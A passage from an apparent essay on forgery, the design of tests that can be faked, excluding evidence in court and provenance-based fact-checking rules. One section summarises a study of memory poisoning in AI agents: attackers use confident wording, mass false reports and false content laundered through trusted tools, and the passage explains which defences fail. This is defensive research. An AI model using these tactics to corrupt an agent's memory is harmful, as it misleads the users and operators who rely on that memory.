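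Frankel and Kartik's site chooses a weight, whereas Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, allow any kind of test. In their model, a designer commits to a test, an agent knows the test and can secretly falsify what goes into it, and a receiver sees the result and decides whether to approve or reject. In their main example, an environmental regulator is both designer and receiver, and the agent is a carmaker that can fit a device to reduce emissions during testing.

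Suppose a car's margin, the amount by which it beats the legal emissions limit, is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2. A car complies if its margin is at least 0. Approval is worth 1 to the carmaker, and making the margin look larger by d costs γ × d ÷ (1 + d), where γ sets how expensive cheating is.

If γ is 2, faking one unit costs exactly 1, the whole value of approval. With a pass mark of 0, carmakers would therefore cheat on every car with a margin between −1 and 0, and those cars would pass. The regulator can prevent this by raising the pass mark to 1. Carmakers then cheat on cars with margins from 0 to 1, because those cars need less than one unit of faking to pass. They don't cheat on cars below 0, which would need more than one unit. Every compliant car passes and every other car fails. Perez-Richet and Skreta call the cheating on compliant cars "productive falsification"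 and prove that an optimal test has to induce it.

When cheating is cheaper, the regulator can't separate the cars as neatly. The table gives the best test's results at four costs of cheating.

| Cost of cheating (γ) | Compliant cars approved | Cars just below the limit approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 80% | 13% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, some cars that break the limit could profitably cheat to reach even the highest possible pass mark. The best test gives those cars a small chance of passing honestly, just large enough that cheating isn't worth the cost. In the third row, the regulator also has to fail one compliant car in five, because guaranteed approval would make cheating worthwhile for much worse cars. In the last row, cheating is free, so the test provides no information, and the regulator rejects every car because the average one breaks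 the limit. This matches what Simmons and Maurer found for messages without a secret key.

A fact-checker can apply the first row by asking for more evidence than a true claim strictly needs, such as the original video file and two others filmed from the same spot. This demand is useful if a real witness can meet it much more easily than a forger can. If an AI model can generate all three videos in a minute, the demand mostly burdens witnesses.

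### Making borderline items costly to fake

Detection technology can restore some of the lost information. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the receiver learns how often the agent falsifies, but not which items are false. The designer can then add a middle grade that loses its value as soon as the agent falsifies.

Suppose a dealer offers an archive 100 letters, of which 30 are real. The archive gains one unit from each real letter it buys and loses one from each fake. The dealer can doctor a fake at no cost so that the test treats it as real. The test deliberately blurs its results, giving these grades if the dealer doctors nothing:

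| Grade | Real letters | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 0 |
| Borderline | 10 | 10 |
| Fail | 0 | 60 |

The archive buys the 40 letters graded "pass" or "borderline" and comes out 20 units ahead, compared with 30 if it could identify every fake. The borderline letters are only just worth buying. If the dealer doctors even one fake, the archive should expect more fakes than real letters among them, so it stops buying them. The dealer would then have to doctor 30 fakes to get back to selling 40 letters, so cheating gains the dealer nothing.

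Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, in their model with two kinds of item, the best test with detection gives the receiver at least half the value of full information, even if falsifying is free. But the threat works only on someone who has other items to lose. It could deter a photo agency or a dealer who returns every month, but not a forger who sends one letter from a new e-mail address and has no honest borderline letters to protect.

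### Why a court might exclude relevant evidence

Courts sometimes give relevant evidence no weight at all instead of discounting it. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is "substantially outweighed" by a danger such as misleading the jury. This conflicts with what Bull and Watson (2017) call the traditional "information theory" of evidence, in which competent fact-finders always benefit from more information. In the next version of their paper, *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (2018), they defend exclusion without assuming that jurors reason badly.

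Their model has a litigant and a jury. The litigant privately knows something about whether their claim is true, and may also have a document that bears on it, which they can show or withhold. The jury sees only what the litigant shows, then estimates the probability that the claim is true.

For example, a man on trial for robbing a store at 10 p.m. has a security video that shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have driven to the store in time, but such a video is still more likely to exist if he is innocent. Bull and Watson call this the face-value signal. The jury also learns something from his decision to show the video, because guilty and innocent defendants may decide differently.

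The second kind of inference can go wrong even if everyone is rational. An innocent defendant may withhold the video because he fears the jury will see it as a guilty man's prepared alibi, while a guilty defendant may show it because he expects the jury to take it at face value. If the jury believes that only innocent defendants show such videos, it will become more confident of innocence exactly when the defendant is guilty. A very strong video avoids this problem. It helps the defendant whatever the jury thinks of his motives, so every defendant who has one will show it.

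Bull and Watson prove that when the litigant's private knowledge is strong compared with the document, the worst possible loss from allowing the document is greater than the largest possible gain from its face-value signal. A court that wants to guard against the worst case should therefore exclude it.

Whether the evidence can mislead depends largely on that cautious standard. If defendants and jurors predict each other correctly, it misleads no one. The conditions under which it can mislead can also be narrow. In Bull and Watson's example, based on an old lawsuit over a fall on a theater's carpeted stairs, the plaintiff had shown that two girls fell there weeks earlier, when the carpet was loose. With their numbers, and setting aside one odd case, this evidence could mislead only if the plaintiff would have recognized a loose carpet at least 92% of the time.

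In the model, chance determines which documents exist, so it covers selective disclosure rather than forgery. Bull and Watson mention a criminal who plans ahead and walks past the stadium camera before driving to the store. They expect that when people can create evidence this way, excluding some of it can be best even if everyone predicts everyone else correctly, but they leave that analysis to later work. This case matters most for forgeries. If stadium videos reliably led to acquittals, more robbers would visit the stadium first, and the videos would lose their value for innocent people too.

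Exclusion can be conditional. Bull and Watson also show that when two documents are weak alone but strong together, a court may do best to admit them only as a bundle. A fact-checker could treat a leaked memo this way, giving it no weight until someone also provides evidence of where it came from.

### Capping belief by provenance in an AI agent's memory

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests a rule of this kind in software. AI agents often store facts from earlier sessions, such as which database a project uses, and an attacker can try to plant false ones. Singh's system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with every new report.

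In a simulation with contradictory reports, the system did well only when each report came with a reliability that reflected its real source. It then scored 100 out of 100, compared with 74.3 for simply believing the latest report. When it gave every report the same reliability, it scored 67.1, below the 73.5 for believing the latest report.

Singh then had a language model estimate reliability from wording. It gave confident statements an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. In four kinds of scenario, where confident speakers were usually right, the system again scored 100, compared with 90 for a language model that read all the original statements. In the fifth kind, the true statement was hedged and the false one confident, and the system scored 0. Believing the latest report instead scored 42, so relying on tone was worse than ignoring it. An attacker can easily produce this situation.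 When Singh phrased false reports with words like "confirmed" and "verified", the model gave them an average reliability of 0.96.

Singh's solution is to cap reliability by provenance:

reliability used = the smaller of the channel's rating and the rating from the wording

Hesitant wording can still lower trust, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's rating. In another simulation, four trusted reports established a fact and an attacker sent up to 50 false ones through a channel rated 0.2. The attack never succeeded when the channel's rating capped trust. It always succeeded when the system judged reports by their wording, and 50 reports were also enough to defeat a majority vote.

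The cap holds for channels rated up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. When a fact has two possible values, each report from a channel rated r multiplies the odds of the value it names by r/(1 − r). At a rating of 0.5 this factor is 1, so even 50 reports leave the odds unchanged. At 0.6 it is 1.5, so 50 reports of the same value multiply its odds by more than 600 million if the system treats them as independent.

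The formula has a different weakness when r is below 0.5. At 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so each report counts against the value it names. If the software applies the formula as written, an attacker could discredit the true value in the memory by sending 50 reports of it. Setting r to 0.5 for every channel rated lower than that would avoid this, because those channels' reports would then have no effect.

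The cap also fails if false content passes through a trusted tool and picks up that tool's rating. Such attacks succeeded every time. People who deposited forgeries in ancient temples exploited the same weakness. To stop such attacks, the system would have to label content by its original source and keep the label through every step. Singh simulated this labeling but did not build it. Singh also assigned the channel ratings by hand, and a real system would have to work them out.

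### A decision rule with numbers

A fact-checker could combine these ideas in a simple rule:

1. Set the prior from what was known before the item arrived. The item's agreement with expectations is already included in it and earns no further credit.
2. Establish which channel the item really came through. If this isn't possible, use r = 0.5.
3. Multiply the prior odds by r/(1 − r) once for each independent channel. This is the factor derived earlier for a forger who pushes one particular claim.
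4. Accept the claim if its probability is above 90%. Call it false only if there is evidence against it, such as an official record that contradicts it. Otherwise, call it unverified.

A content check can still be enough to reject an item, as it was for the Hitler diaries, but passing a check that the forger could have prepared for is no evidence that the item is genuine.

| Prior | Channel | Bayes factor | Probability | Verdict |
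|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Unknown, r = 0.5 | 1 | 20% | Unverified |
| 20% | One authenticated, r = 0.99 | 99 | 96% | Accept |
| 0.1% | One authenticated, r = 0.99 | 99 | 9% | Unverified |
| 0.1% | Two independent, each r = 0.99 | 9,801 | 91% | Accept |

The first two rows could describe the same letter with the same wording. They differ only because the fact-checker in the second row has confirmed that the letter came from a press office with a good record. The third row shows that a good channel isn't enough for a very surprising claim. With an r of 0.99, one channel can raise a claim's probability above 90% only if its prior is at least about 8%.

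A forger who takes over a trusted channel faces the same limit, so they would be wise to choose a plausible lie. If even 2% of the messages that seem to come from the press office are false messages from someone else, the effective r falls from 0.99 to about 0.97, and the probability of the claim in the second row reaches only 89%.

Because a forger can build a good record on routine claims, r should be measured on checked claims of the kind a forger would want to push. If forgers change their behavior because of the rule, the fact-checker has to measure r again.

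### Two channels with one origin

The last row of the table holds only if the two channels are independent. If both got the claim from the same press release, the factor of 99 applies only once, and the probability stays at 9%.

Usually the fact-checker isn't sure. Let q be the probability that the second channel just repeats the first, so that the two are right or wrong together. The Bayes factor for both reports is then

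[q × r + (1 − q) × r²] ÷ [q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × (1 − r)²]

For a claim with a prior of 0.1% and channels with an r of 0.99, this gives:

| Probability of a shared origin (q) | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 100% | 9% |

A 1% chance that the two channels share an origin is enough to bring the claim's probability below the 90% threshold. That chance has to be less than about one in a thousand to keep the probability above 90%. Two such channels would independently report the same false claim only about once in 10,000 times, so a 1% chance of a shared origin roughly doubles their joint errors and halves the Bayes factor.

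Two newspapers can each sign their articles with a secure key and still rely on the same anonymous official, so authentication doesn't show that their reports are independent. The fact-checker has to find out how each newspaper learned of the event, and group the reports by origin before multiplying their likelihood ratios. If neither newspaper explains its sourcing, it is safer to count their reports as one. For the most surprising claims, a different kind of evidence, such as a satellite image to supplement a witness's account, is usually more useful than another article because it is less likely to share a source with the existing evidence.

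### What demanding provenance costs

Under this rule, a report from an unknown person never raises the probability of a claim. Of 100 anonymous reports with a prior of 20%, about 20 are true, and the fact-checker leaves all 20 unverified. The rule is reasonable because accepting all 100 would mean accepting about 80 false ones, but it still puts people with true stories at a disadvantage. Singh found a similar problem when true corrections came through a channel rated 0.3. The system's accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most conflicting reports.

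Requiring authentication excludes some honest witnesses more than others. Suppose two groups of witnesses are equally honest, but nine in ten members of the first group have a press card, a recent phone or an employer who will confirm their identity, compared with one in ten members of the second. If all their claims have a prior of 20% and the fact-checker accepts only authenticated reports, it will accept 90% of the first group's true reports and 10% of the second's. Refugees, prisoners and employees who fear dismissal are likely to be in the second group, and they often have the most important things to report. Goodale defended consistency checks because of a similar worry about leaks.

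A trusted intermediary, such as a reporter who has met a source and knows where she works, can vouch for her without publishing her name. The fact-checker can then use the reporter's r instead of 0.5. But a forger can exploit this by deceiving the reporter, who then passes on a false claim with a good rating. The reporter should therefore explain what they checked, even if they can't reveal who told them. A fact-checker can also look for evidence that places little burden on the witness, such as weather records or another video from the same street.

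The 90% threshold is also a choice. It is right if accepting a falsehood is nine times as bad as failing to accept a truth. That ratio may suit a claim that a politician has taken bribes. For a report that a dam is about to fail, missing the truth is far worse, and a 9% probability is enough to justify passing on the report as unconfirmed and calling the dam's operator.

All of this requires a system that can answer "unverified". A system that can answer only "true" or "false" would have to call the claim in the third row of the decision table false, and it would be wrong about nine such claims in a hundred. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro. An "unverified" verdict is most useful when the system also explains what evidence is missing. Readers who see "The only source is an account created yesterday, and the ministry has not replied" know why the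 claim is uncertain and what would settle it.

The verdict "unverified" can also be misused. A system that called everything unverified would never make a false statement, but it would be useless, so its developers should measure how many true claims it eventually accepts as well as how many false ones it avoids accepting. An official accused in a genuine leak would welcome that verdict and could try to preserve it by refusing to confirm documents. The fact-checker should treat that silence, like a denial, as weak evidence and look for a source that the official doesn't control.
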